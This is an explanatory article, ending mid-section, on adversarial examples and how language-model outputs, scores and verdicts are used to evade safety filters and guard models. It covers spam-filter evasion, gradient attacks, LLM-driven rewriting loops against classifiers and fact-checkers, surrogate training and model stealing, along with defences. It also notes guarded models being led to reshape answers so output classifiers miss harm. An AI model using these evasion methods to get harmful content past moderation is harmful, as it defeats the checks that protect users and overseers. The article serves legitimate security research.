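# Adversarial examples made from a model's own outputs, and how manipulated outputs get past safety filters

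## What is an adversarial example, and what does a safety filter do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misjudge it, without changing its meaning to a human. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the textbook case, in which a photograph of a panda is changed too slightly for the eye to notice, but an image classifier no longer labels it as a panda. With text, the alteration is a reworded sentence or an added phrase.

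A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether to let through a request to an AI model or the model's answer. Companies put these filters, collectively also called a moderation layer, around chatbots and other products built on language models to block things like threats or help with weapons. The filters are machine-learning models too, so they also have adversarial examples. The language models around them produce large amounts of text, scores and verdicts, all of which can help someone make a filter misclassify something.

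### A score and a threshold

A filter computes a score that rises with its estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. It blocks text that scores above a threshold and lets the rest through.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in email spam filters. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes two popular types, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, as a list of weights and a threshold. In naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so the weight is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the features, mostly words, that it finds in a message. Lowd and Meek's filter had just under 290,000 features and learned from about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

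Many of today's filters are language models. One trained for this job is called a guard model. Nobody can read its weights as a list of suspicious words, but it still produces a score. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns an overall flag, plus a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm.

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks harmless text and a false negative, or miss, when it lets harmful text through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowd and Meek held false positives at 10% and compared their filters by how much they missed. That rate was tolerable in an experiment with noisy labels but would be far too high for a chatbot. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.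 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the first version would cause 3,800 interruptions and the later one 500, most of them presumably of people with ordinary questions.

A filter's refusal rate is the share of ordinary traffic it blocks. A low rate means little alone, because a filter that blocks nothing has a refusal rate of zero. Researchers therefore tend to fix the refusal rate first and then count misses. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two filter designs so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and then compared how well they resisted attacks.

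A filter can also be evaluated across all thresholds at once by plotting precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, against recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports areas from 0.95 for sexual content down to 0.64 for threatening harassment. The test data were samples of public text, so these figures measure ordinary mistakes, not resistance to deliberate evasion.

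### Where filters sit around a language model

The innermost safeguard is not a separate filter at all. In refusal training, developers train the language model itself to decline harmful requests. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, call this a model-level defence and contrast it with system-level filters, which stand outside the model and leave its weights alone. They write the whole pipeline as

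Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the user's prompt. The inner filter reads the prompt, the language model answers it, and the outer filter reads the answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should prevent. By this formula it has to succeed several times over: the inner filter must pass the prompt, the model must comply, the outer filter must pass the answer, and what comes out must still do harm. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such filters, likewise count an attack as successful only if it beats both the model's own training and the filter.

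What a filter can catch depends on what it reads. An input classifier reads only the request. It can block a request before the model runs, but it has to predict from the request what the answer would be. An output classifier reads only the answer, where any harm would appear, but the answer's meaning may depend on the request. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off once the score crosses the threshold. In contrast, when an application streams its answers, OpenAI's service returns scores only after the answer is complete. An exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer.

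Some filters are activation probes, small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) instead of its text. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway, and Cunningham and colleagues use one as a first screen for all traffic. Wang and colleagues sort filters by whether they act before, during or after the model generates an answer, a scheme that *HE-Guardrail* (2026) still follows. They also sort filters by whether they judge a token, a whole prompt or answer, or an entire conversation at a time. A filter that judges messages one at a time will have trouble with a request spread over several.

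A moderation service is a filter that one company runs and other companies call from their own products. Each product's developer decides what to do with the result. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that the service can flag even a refusal if it discusses harmful content. The same text may therefore pass in one product and fail in another that uses the same service.

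### From spam to images

People were shaping text to mislead classifiers long before chatbots existed. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted that spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. They modelled this as a formal game in which each change to a message lowers its spam score but also reduces the spammer's gain. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the score below the filter's threshold with the smallest reduction, and gives up if that reduction would exceed the value of a delivered message. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) regard this as the first seminal work and complain that later researchers kept dating the field's start to 2014.

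The early spam filters were linear, meaning that they added up weights, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 test of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy its designers could think of worked on 0.025% of the samples. But that strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifiers, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and fooled them too, including PDF detectors.

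Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. The resulting pictures looked unchanged, but the network labelled them "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, while changes designed to fool it, more than ten times smaller, reduced its accuracy to zero.

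### A filter small enough to work by hand

Why should tiny changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear filter:

s(x) = w·x + b

Here x is a list of input numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. The filter blocks x if s(x) is above 0.

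Suppose each input consists of 1,000 numbers, and every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative. The filter blocks an input that scores +1.5. Now suppose each number in that input shifts by 0.1, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so all 1,000 together lower it by 2. The score is now −0.5, and the input passes.

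In general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and a shift of ε to each input, the score moves by εmn if every shift pushes it in the same direction. The effect grows with n even though each input still shifts by only ε. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the score would have moved by only 0.2. Random noise is a poor attack because most of its shifts cancel. If coin tosses decided whether each of the 1,000 inputs went up or down, the score would typically move by about 0.06 (0.002 times the square root of 1,000).

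The filter could compensate for the shift by lowering its threshold. But to be sure of catching every input that scored above 0 before the shift, it would have to block everything above −2, including any ordinary traffic that scores between −2 and 0.

A shift of 0.075 would have been enough to bring the score down to the threshold. The smallest change that works shows how sensitive the filter is, and much of the early work on images looked for it. But Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. An attacker will more plausibly make the largest change available to get the filter as confidently wrong as possible, so Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier at increasing strengths of attack and plotting how quickly its performance falls.

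For neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of w. Their fast gradient sign method shifts each input value by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. On a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A network with several layers misread 89.4% of altered digits. In both cases ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not small, but people can still read such digits easily.

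The toy filter proves that many small coordinated changes are enough to fool a classifier, but not that real networks fail for that reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument and found that a normal image and its adversarial counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

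One component of current safety systems does resemble the toy example, though. The activation probe of Cunningham and colleagues computes a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike in the toy example, an attacker who can only enter text cannot change the activations one by one and is limited to those that some text produces.

### What changes for text

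An attacker can't change a word gradually, as they can a pixel's brightness, because a word is either in the sentence or not. The rule that no input may change by more than 0.1 also has no counterpart for text, because the size of an edit is a bad guide to its effect on meaning. For example, inserting "not" is a small edit, but it can reverse what a sentence means.

Suppose a filter is meant to flag negative film reviews. It gives "dull" a weight of 1.2 and "disappointing" a weight of 1.0, ignores most other words, and adds a constant of −0.7. "A dull film with a disappointing ending" scores +1.5, and the filter flags it. Replacing "dull" with "soporific", which rarely appeared in the filter's training data and has a weight of 0.1, and "disappointing" with "botched", which has a weight of 0.2, lowers the score to −0.4. The filter no longer flags the review, although it is still negative.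 Replacing "dull" with "delightful" could also lower the score, but the result would not be an adversarial example because the review's meaning would change.

Dalvi and colleagues had already posed the problem of choosing among such edits for spam, where each change brings the spammer a loss and a gain. It is as hard as the knapsack problem, in which the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check, but they found an approximate method that is fast enough in practice. They limited changes in meaning by assuming that a spammer stops editing when the message would no longer sell the product.

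Spammers could also do something easier: leave the message as it was and add innocent words. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights of their two filters so that added words totalling −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. The most innocent feature had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. To get half of the blocked spam through, a spammer would therefore need eight features of that strength for the naive Bayes filter but only two for the maximum entropy filter, even though the latter was more accurate, with 31% fewer misses. The spammer would also have to know which features these are.

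Guard models respond to more than single words, so the simplest version of this trick doesn't work on them. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), changing a text's form while keeping its meaning can still mislead guard models, and filtering by wording alone is fragile.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access has the filter's weights and can calculate directly which changes help most. Dalvi and colleagues assumed this level of access. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and instead studied reverse-engineering, or what an attacker can work out about a classifier without knowing it beforehand. Full access is realistic for guard models whose developers publish the weights, and Biggio and Roli recommend assuming it in tests regardless, because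 it gives the worst case.

An attacker with score-only access can submit text and see its score, but can't see the model's weights. The attacker can check the score after each edit, and a drop from 1.5 to 1.4 shows that the edit helped. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation service have this kind of access to it.

If the filter returns only a verdict, the attacker learns only whether the text passed. An edit that lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.2 without changing the verdict looks the same as one that does nothing. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that this case matters most in practice, because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Attacks are harder in this case but still possible. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes some methods that search along the boundary between the two verdicts, and others that train a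 surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and develop the attack on it. An attack developed on the surrogate transfers if it also fools the real target.

The spam experiments measured how much seeing a filter's verdicts helps an attacker. Lowd and Meek first tried attacks without feedback. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam past either filter. When the attacker could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough.

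John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, had shown something similar at a conference in January 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls that only 0.04% of his messages got through when he added random words. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, used remote images to detect which ones arrived, and trained a second filter on the results to find a small set of words that worked. He thought the attack was impractical, and a mail program that didn't load remote images would cut off the feedback.

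The number of attempts an attacker can make therefore matters a lot. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish the ordinary user, who can send prompts and read the replies, from an adversary who sends many prompts and adjusts each one to the last response. They list query limits among the defences against this adversary. Biggio and Roli object to the idea of attacks with "zero knowledge", since even at the start an attacker knows what the filter is for and can guess from that roughly what data its developers trained it on.

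### Three ways a model's outputs enter an attack

In the most direct case, the text a model generates is itself the adversarial example. For instance, a language model might reword a negative film review until a sentiment classifier labels it positive.

An attacker can also use a model's scores and answers to decide which edits to keep, or to train a surrogate, as Graham-Cumming did when he trained his second filter on the verdicts of his first.

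The remaining possibility is that a user gets the guarded model to reshape its answer so that an output classifier no longer recognises it as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's earlier filters, and it was one of their reasons for moving to exchange classifiers.

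## How can a model's own output be used to fool it?

Someone trying to fool a safety filter can have a language model write the text. If the filter is itself a language model, the same model can both write the text and judge it. The filter's outputs also help, because each score or verdict gives some information about the boundary between what the filter allows and what it blocks.

### A model that rewrites film reviews

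Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, tried this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, using a method they called PromptAttack. One test used SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews that a classifier has to label as positive or negative. GPT-3.5 first labelled a sentence. In a separate request, the researchers gave it the same sentence with the correct label and asked for a new version that kept the meaning but would get the opposite label. GPT-3.5 then labelled the new version without seeing the old one.

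Each request also specified one of nine kinds of small change, from a typing error to a paraphrase of the whole sentence. One reviewer compared a film to a long sled-dog race: "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did." GPT-3.5 correctly labelled this as negative. It then added "simply" after "just" and labelled the new sentence as positive, although the review was still clearly negative.

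In the strongest version of the method, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 five worked examples of the change they wanted. They also tried all nine kinds of change on every sentence and kept a version that changed the model's verdict, choosing the one closest in meaning to the original if several did.

To rule out rewrites that changed the verdict only by changing the meaning, Xu and colleagues checked every new version x′ of a text x with what they called a fidelity filter:

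g(x, x′) = x′ if h_word(x, x′) ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT(x, x′) ≥ τ₂; otherwise g(x, x′) = x

Here h_word is the share of words that differ, and h_BERT is the BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the program pairs each word of one text with the most similar word of the other. If the new version changes too many words or its BERTScore is too low, the classifier receives the original instead, and the attack counts as a failure. For changes to letters and single words, the limit on h_word, τ₁, was 15%. Changes to whole sentences were checked only by BERTScore, because a good paraphrase may replace most of the words.

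The film reviews from the toy filter show that limiting the share of changed words is a crude way to preserve meaning. "A soporific film with a botched ending" differs from "A dull film with a disappointing ending" in two of seven words, or 29%. A 15% limit rejects this change, although the meaning is much the same. It allows replacing only "dull" with "delightful", which changes the meaning but only 14% of the words. The BERTScore is supposed to catch such cases, but words with opposite meanings tend to occur in the same contexts, so a language model may represent them with similar numbers.

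The attack success rate was the share of sentences that GPT-3.5 misjudged after the attack, out of those it had judged correctly before. It was 75.23% on SST-2 and 39.61% on QQP, a task in which the classifier decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Xu and colleagues compared these results with those of AdvGLUE, an older set of altered texts that other researchers had developed against smaller models. Its success rates against GPT-3.5 were 33.04% on SST-2 and 14.76% on QQP.

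Some of this gain came from having more tries. AdvGLUE uses the same texts for every model, whereas PromptAttack had nine attempts at each sentence, and the researchers could see which ones worked. Averaged over all tasks, no single kind of change succeeded more than 17% of the time, but picking the best of the nine succeeded 48.34% of the time. GPT-3.5 only had to produce varied versions that kept the original meaning, some of which it happened to misclassify, and this required no insight into its own weaknesses.

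The examples also raised the success rate of plain paraphrasing on SST-2 from 10.41% to 39.18%. But on Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in the study, the average success rate fell from 50.82% to 40.08% because the model tended to copy the layout of the examples and return two sentences joined by an arrow, which the fidelity filter rejected.

### Rewrites for newer models

A fixed set of small changes did not work for long. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues ran PromptAttack against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two later models that newer ones have since replaced. They left out the fidelity filter to give the method its best chance, but it still succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases on any of the five data sets. These contained spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false political statements rather than the film reviews behind the earlier 75% success rate, so the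 drop reflects a change of task as well as of model.

Their own method tailors the rewrite to each text. It prompts a language model for the likely reason behind the target's verdict, then uses further prompts to turn that reason into instructions, write a new version and rate its similarity to the original. If the verdict has not changed or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with this feedback, up to eight times. Against GPT-4o, the method succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the data set, at an average cost of seven cents per text. A simpler version, in which the only feedback to the rewriting model was whether it had succeeded, worked in 25% to 92% of cases and cost 1.5 cents per text.

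*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests a more limited attacker against automatic fact-checkers, which search for evidence on a political claim and then declare it true or false. The attacker saw only that verdict and had ten queries per claim. One instance of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another revised the rewriting instructions after each failure.

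Three fact-checkers built on recent language models gave a wrong verdict on 19.95%, 30.35% and 40.34% of the rewritten claims. An older one that matched keywords failed on 97.02%. Conventional attacks, which swap single words or letters, succeeded at most 3.90% of the time on the three modern systems. These attacks need scores, so the researchers had to develop them on a surrogate model, which put them at a disadvantage.

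Bethany and colleagues also ran their attack without revising the instructions, so GPT-4o just tried again. This succeeded 14.55% to 35.92% of the time. Learning from the verdicts added between 4 and 10 percentage points on the modern systems. Most of the effect therefore came from a capable model writing whole new sentences, rather than from what it learned about the target.

### Why fluent text is hard to spot

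Random edits, such as scrambling a word's letters or adding a string of stray symbols, look odd to a reader. A program can also detect them by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. A perplexity of 200 means the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones.

Language models can easily predict text that a language model has written. The political claims in the fact-checking experiment had an average perplexity of 207 before the attack, while the successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111. A detector that looks for unusual text would therefore have given the originals higher suspicion scores. Sultana and colleagues tested such a detector, with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean texts. It missed between 91% and 100% of the rewrites from their more elaborate method.

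They also asked language models to look for signs of manipulation. These detectors caught every text in which an attacker had openly inserted an instruction to the classifier, with no false alarms. But the detectors missed at least 92% of the fluent rewrites and often flagged harmless texts instead. AI-text detectors, which try to tell machine-written text from human writing, are not a safe fallback, because Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) report in *StealthRL* that paraphrasing can sharply reduce their detection rates too.

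Text with low perplexity can still be nonsense. Suppose a program searches for text to which a generating model assigns high probability and which a classifier labels harmless. If the generator is small and the threshold badly chosen, the search often ends with a string of seemingly random words that fools both models. Such a string is of little use for testing a filter, because no real user would write it and it has no clear meaning for the filter to miss.

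### Has the true label survived?

A high success rate is evidence against a filter only if the rewritten text still deserves its original label. When Sultana and colleagues read their rewrites, they found that many had become milder. The hateful posts and toxic comments were less aggressive, and placeholders had often replaced the links and phone numbers in spam. Some of the false political statements had become descriptions of fictional scenarios, but the model that checked similarity still gave them high scores.

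So the classifier may have been right about some of these texts. The 97% success rate against GPT-4o on hateful posts is the highest in that part of the study, but this was also one of the tasks where the softening was most noticeable. We can't know how much of that 97% would remain unless people relabel the rewrites.

The fact-checking study has a similar weakness. Bethany and colleagues required each rewrite to pass two numerical tests of similarity, a check by GPT-4o that the core assertion was unchanged, and another check for grammar and readability. Three people had helped to set the numerical thresholds by judging 200 pairs of claims, but nobody systematically judged the successful rewrites. The words "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" became more common in those rewrites. A claim that something might have happened can be true even when the claim that it did happen is false, so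 some of the verdicts counted as errors may be defensible.

The same analysis led to a partial remedy. Because the rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o restate each rewrite in plain language before it reached the fact-checker. This cut the attack's success rate from 30.35% to 10.57% on one system and roughly halved it on the other two modern ones. This defence works less well when the restating model removes what the filter should find. When Sultana and colleagues tried paraphrasing as a defence, it often made hateful posts even milder.

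A deception classifier is a better target for an experiment than a toxicity classifier, because rewording a text is less likely to change its correct label. A story is a lie or not depending on whether the events happened, and rewording can't change that as long as the story stays the same. Toxicity is largely a matter of wording, so any rewording of a comment may change whether it is toxic.

### People against a model

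*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell truthful personal stories from invented ones, with 78% accuracy. They then had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite stories to change the classifier's verdict. Both had instructions to keep the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The experiment used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that no one could succeed with a trivial change.

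To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, 349 other people read the stories next to short summaries of the originals and rated how realistically one followed from the other. The unaltered stories went through the same test as a baseline. The language model's rewrites scored as well as the originals. The human rewrites scored lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 with the lowest ratings. Pfründer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Attackers in that experiment replaced single words, and the automated attacks often failed to preserve meaning or grammar, while the human ones preserved them better.

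After this and other exclusions, 501 sequences of attempts remained, 223 by people and 278 by the model. They succeeded at these rates:

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as the truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make the truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People did about equally well in both directions. The model did far better than people at one task but could barely do the other. On the task it could do, it reached its best result after 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 4.2 for people.

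The changes in wording suggest why. People used fewer words about thinking when they wanted to sound truthful and more when they wanted to sound deceptive, but the model used fewer in both cases. Both kinds of model rewrite had more of the features psychologists associate with true accounts, such as sensory detail.

Any machine rewriting might make a story look more truthful to this classifier, even without an instruction to fool it. Pfründer and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 for a plain paraphrase, with no mention of lies or classifiers. After one attempt, 35.4% of the lies passed as true, compared with 53.8% under the adversarial instruction. The instruction accounts for the 18-point difference, but most of the first-attempt effect occurred without it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish or translate a statement could therefore cause the same error by accident. Part of the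 35.4% may also come from the choice of stories, since a classifier's most confident judgments tend to become less certain on any second version.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen true story a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. It fell only from 0.86 to 0.77 after the model's attacks, although the classifier now accepted 91% of the lies. The model had pushed nearly all the stories towards "truthful" without completely mixing up their order, so a stricter threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy if every incoming text were a machine rewrite. After the human attacks the area was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 of pure guessing, and moving the threshold would have helped much less.

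The study covers one classifier and one attacking model, so the asymmetry may not carry over to a guard model. But it gives filter developers a reason to test each direction separately and to include harmless paraphrases as a control. A single average success rate would have hidden that the classifier failed almost completely in one direction.

### What a score gives away

In most of these experiments, the attacker wrote a new version and used the reply to decide what to do next. How useful the reply is depends on whether it is a number or just a yes or no, as the toy filter for negative film reviews shows.

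The filter flags any text that scores above 0, and "A dull film with a disappointing ending" scores 1.5. Removing only "dull" lowers the score to 0.3, so that word has a weight of 1.2. Removing only "disappointing" lowers it to 0.5, so that word has a weight of 1.0. With three queries, an attacker who sees the scores has learned which two words matter and how much each one counts. An attacker who sees only verdicts would learn almost nothing from them, because the filter flags all three texts.

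For any linear filter s(x) = w·x + b, changing only the input xᵢ by δ changes the score by wᵢδ, so dividing the change in score by δ gives the weight wᵢ. With n inputs, n + 1 queries are enough to find every weight, one for the starting score and one for each weight. Subtracting w·x from the starting score then gives b.

Many services return a probability between 0 and 1 instead of the raw score. If they compute it with the usual formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), anyone can recover the score with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They used 650 queries, 65 for each of the ten digits, to copy a handwritten-digit classifier running on Amazon's service. The copying took 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original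 on every input they tested.

A guard model has billions of weights, and nobody can recover them this way. But an attacker doesn't need all the weights, only a good idea of which words matter in one particular text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, measure this by deletion, just as in the film review. The influence of a word t is

I(t) = C(x) − C(x without t)

where C is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Their program concentrates on the words with the greatest influence. To find replacements, they trained a small network by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward was a weighted average of two numbers: how far the classifier's confidence dropped, and how similar the new text was to the old.

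Within 20 queries per text, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT-family classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another to about 2%. That count excludes the queries used to train the network, which an attacker would also have to send to the target or to a stand-in. The targets were also much smaller and older than current guard models. Still, the result shows how quickly an attack can find an error when every query returns a number.

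### What a verdict gives away

A verdict contains at most one bit of information, while a score between 0 and 1 with four decimal places can contain about 13. An attacker who sees only the verdict can make up for the difference by using more queries to find where the verdict changes.

If the earlier linear filter with 1,000 inputs gives an input a score of +1.5, and one of the input's numbers has a weight of 0.02, lowering that number by 75 would bring the score to 0. The attacker doesn't know this, but can test different amounts. The filter still blocks the input when the number is lowered by 50 and passes it when the number is lowered by 100, so the crossing point is between the two. Each further query halves the remaining range, and after about ten the attacker knows the crossing point to within 0.1. If another number crosses at 37.5, its weight must be twice as large.

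This procedure reveals the ratio of the two weights but not their size, so they could be 0.02 and 0.04 or 0.2 and 0.4. The attacker does not need to know the size, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten would not change any verdict. The procedure takes about 10,000 queries for 1,000 weights at this precision, compared with 1,001 when the filter returns scores.

Lowd and Meek had developed this kind of search for spam filters. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on a range of small linear models and found that it took 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as they needed when the model returned scores. The search also requires the attacker to set each input number freely, which isn't possible with text.

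They found a method that needs fewer queries and does not depend on such fine adjustments. They sent some queries, trained their own model on the target's decisions, and chose the next queries from the region where their model was least certain. After an average of 827 queries, their model's outputs matched the target's on more than 99% of inputs. The method worked about as well when the service converted the inputs in a way that ruled out Lowd and Meek's search.

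### Training a surrogate on a target's answers

The model that Tramèr and colleagues trained on the verdicts was a surrogate, as was Graham-Cumming's second spam filter. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for neural networks. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained networks on data its customers uploaded. They supplied the data but didn't know what kind of network MetaMind had built, and they used only the labels the network returned.

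They began with 150 images of digits, asked the target to label them and trained a surrogate on the answers. That first surrogate was poor, with an accuracy of 25%. The difficulty was to find further images worth asking about. Random noise did not work, as a surrogate trained on it failed to learn the task. So they took each image x they already had and made another one from it:

x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x))

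J(x) lists, for each pixel, how strongly the surrogate's output for the image's label responds to a change in that pixel. The sign gives the direction of the step, up or down, and λ is its size, here 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new images therefore lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where the target's labels are most useful for training it. The researchers had the target label the new images, retrained the surrogate on the larger set, and repeated the cycle.

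The set doubled with every round, growing from 100 images to 6,400 after six. The surrogate then classified 81% of the digits correctly, compared with the target's 95%. Because the researchers could inspect the surrogate's inner workings, they could apply the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues to it. They altered 10,000 digits to fool the surrogate, shifting each pixel by 0.3, and sent them to MetaMind. The target misread 84.24% of them. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, the surrogate reached only 67% accuracy, but the target still misread 78.72% of the altered digits.

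On similar services from Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to produce error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. These are old image classifiers, and a shift of 0.3 is clearly visible even if people can still read the digit, but the idea has lasted. Once attackers have a surrogate, they can test any number of changes on it without querying the target. The surrogate does not have to be an accurate copy. In a further test with traffic signs, the least accurate surrogate produced attacks that worked on the target at least as often as those from two more accurate ones. A target's ordinary, harmless answers can also be used to train a surrogate, which is a form of distillation.

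### What hiding the scores achieves

A service can make attacks harder by returning only a verdict, because attackers then need more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 50 times as many for linear models with two classes and up to 100 times as many for some other models. For small neural networks, they used 108,200 queries on average to get a copy that agreed with the target on 98% to 99% of inputs. At the rate Amazon charged then, a hundredth of a cent per query, that many queries would have cost less than eleven dollars. The extra queries can be a bigger obstacle if the service limits or monitors repeated queries.

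Rounding the scores instead of withholding them gives only weak protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks like the one on the digit classifier. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from verdicts alone. An attacker can partly get around rounding by making larger changes to the input. In the toy filter, a score of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.818. Adding 1 to a number with a weight of 0.02 raises the probability to 0.821, but both round to 0.82. Adding 10 instead raises it to 0.846, which rounds to 0.85. Working backwards from the rounded values, the attacker gets a weight of 0.022, close to the true one.

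Hiding scores also hurts legitimate users, such as developers who need the scores from a moderation service like OpenAI's to set thresholds for their own products.

Some attacks hardly need scores. The rewriting attack on fact-checkers worked with ten verdicts per claim, because a good language model proposes plausible versions from the start and the attacker needs the target's verdicts only to find out which one works. Bethany and colleagues put the cost at 30 to 50 cents per claim. As language models get better and cheaper, hiding scores will probably protect less than it did when attackers had to find each change by trial and error.

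The more basic limitation of secrecy is that it doesn't change the filter. The toy filter scores "A soporific film with a botched ending" at −0.4 and lets it through, whether or not it displays that score. An attacker who finds this sentence by luck or with a surrogate will get the same result as one who has studied every weight.

Papernot and colleagues showed that training can hide a network's errors without correcting them. They trained one network on digits that included versions with every pixel shifted by 0.15, then attacked it with shifts of 0.3. It misread 10% of the digits when they calculated the attack from the network itself, and 39% when they calculated it from a surrogate. The training had mostly flattened the network's response close to each digit, so its own gradient no longer pointed towards the errors, an effect they call gradient masking. The surrogate had not gone through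 the same training, so attacks calculated from it could still find those errors. Testing the network only with the direct attack would have made it look much safer than it was.

They then trained another network with shifts of 0.3, the same size the attacks used. Both attacks failed, and the network misread only about 1% of the digits. It had actually learned to read altered digits, at least up to the size of change it had seen. When they increased the shifts to 0.4, the direct attack succeeded again on 30% of the digits.

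## Why does an attack built on one model work on another?

Most of the digits that Papernot and colleagues altered to fool their surrogate also fooled MetaMind's much more accurate classifier. Language models can fail in the same way. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a 2023 attack that researchers developed on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The attack also worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5.

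Researchers have suggested that an attack may transfer because the two models draw similar boundaries between classes, rely on the same easily disrupted features, or represent inputs in similar ways internally. These explanations overlap, and each must also explain why many attacks don't transfer.

### Two filters with similar weights

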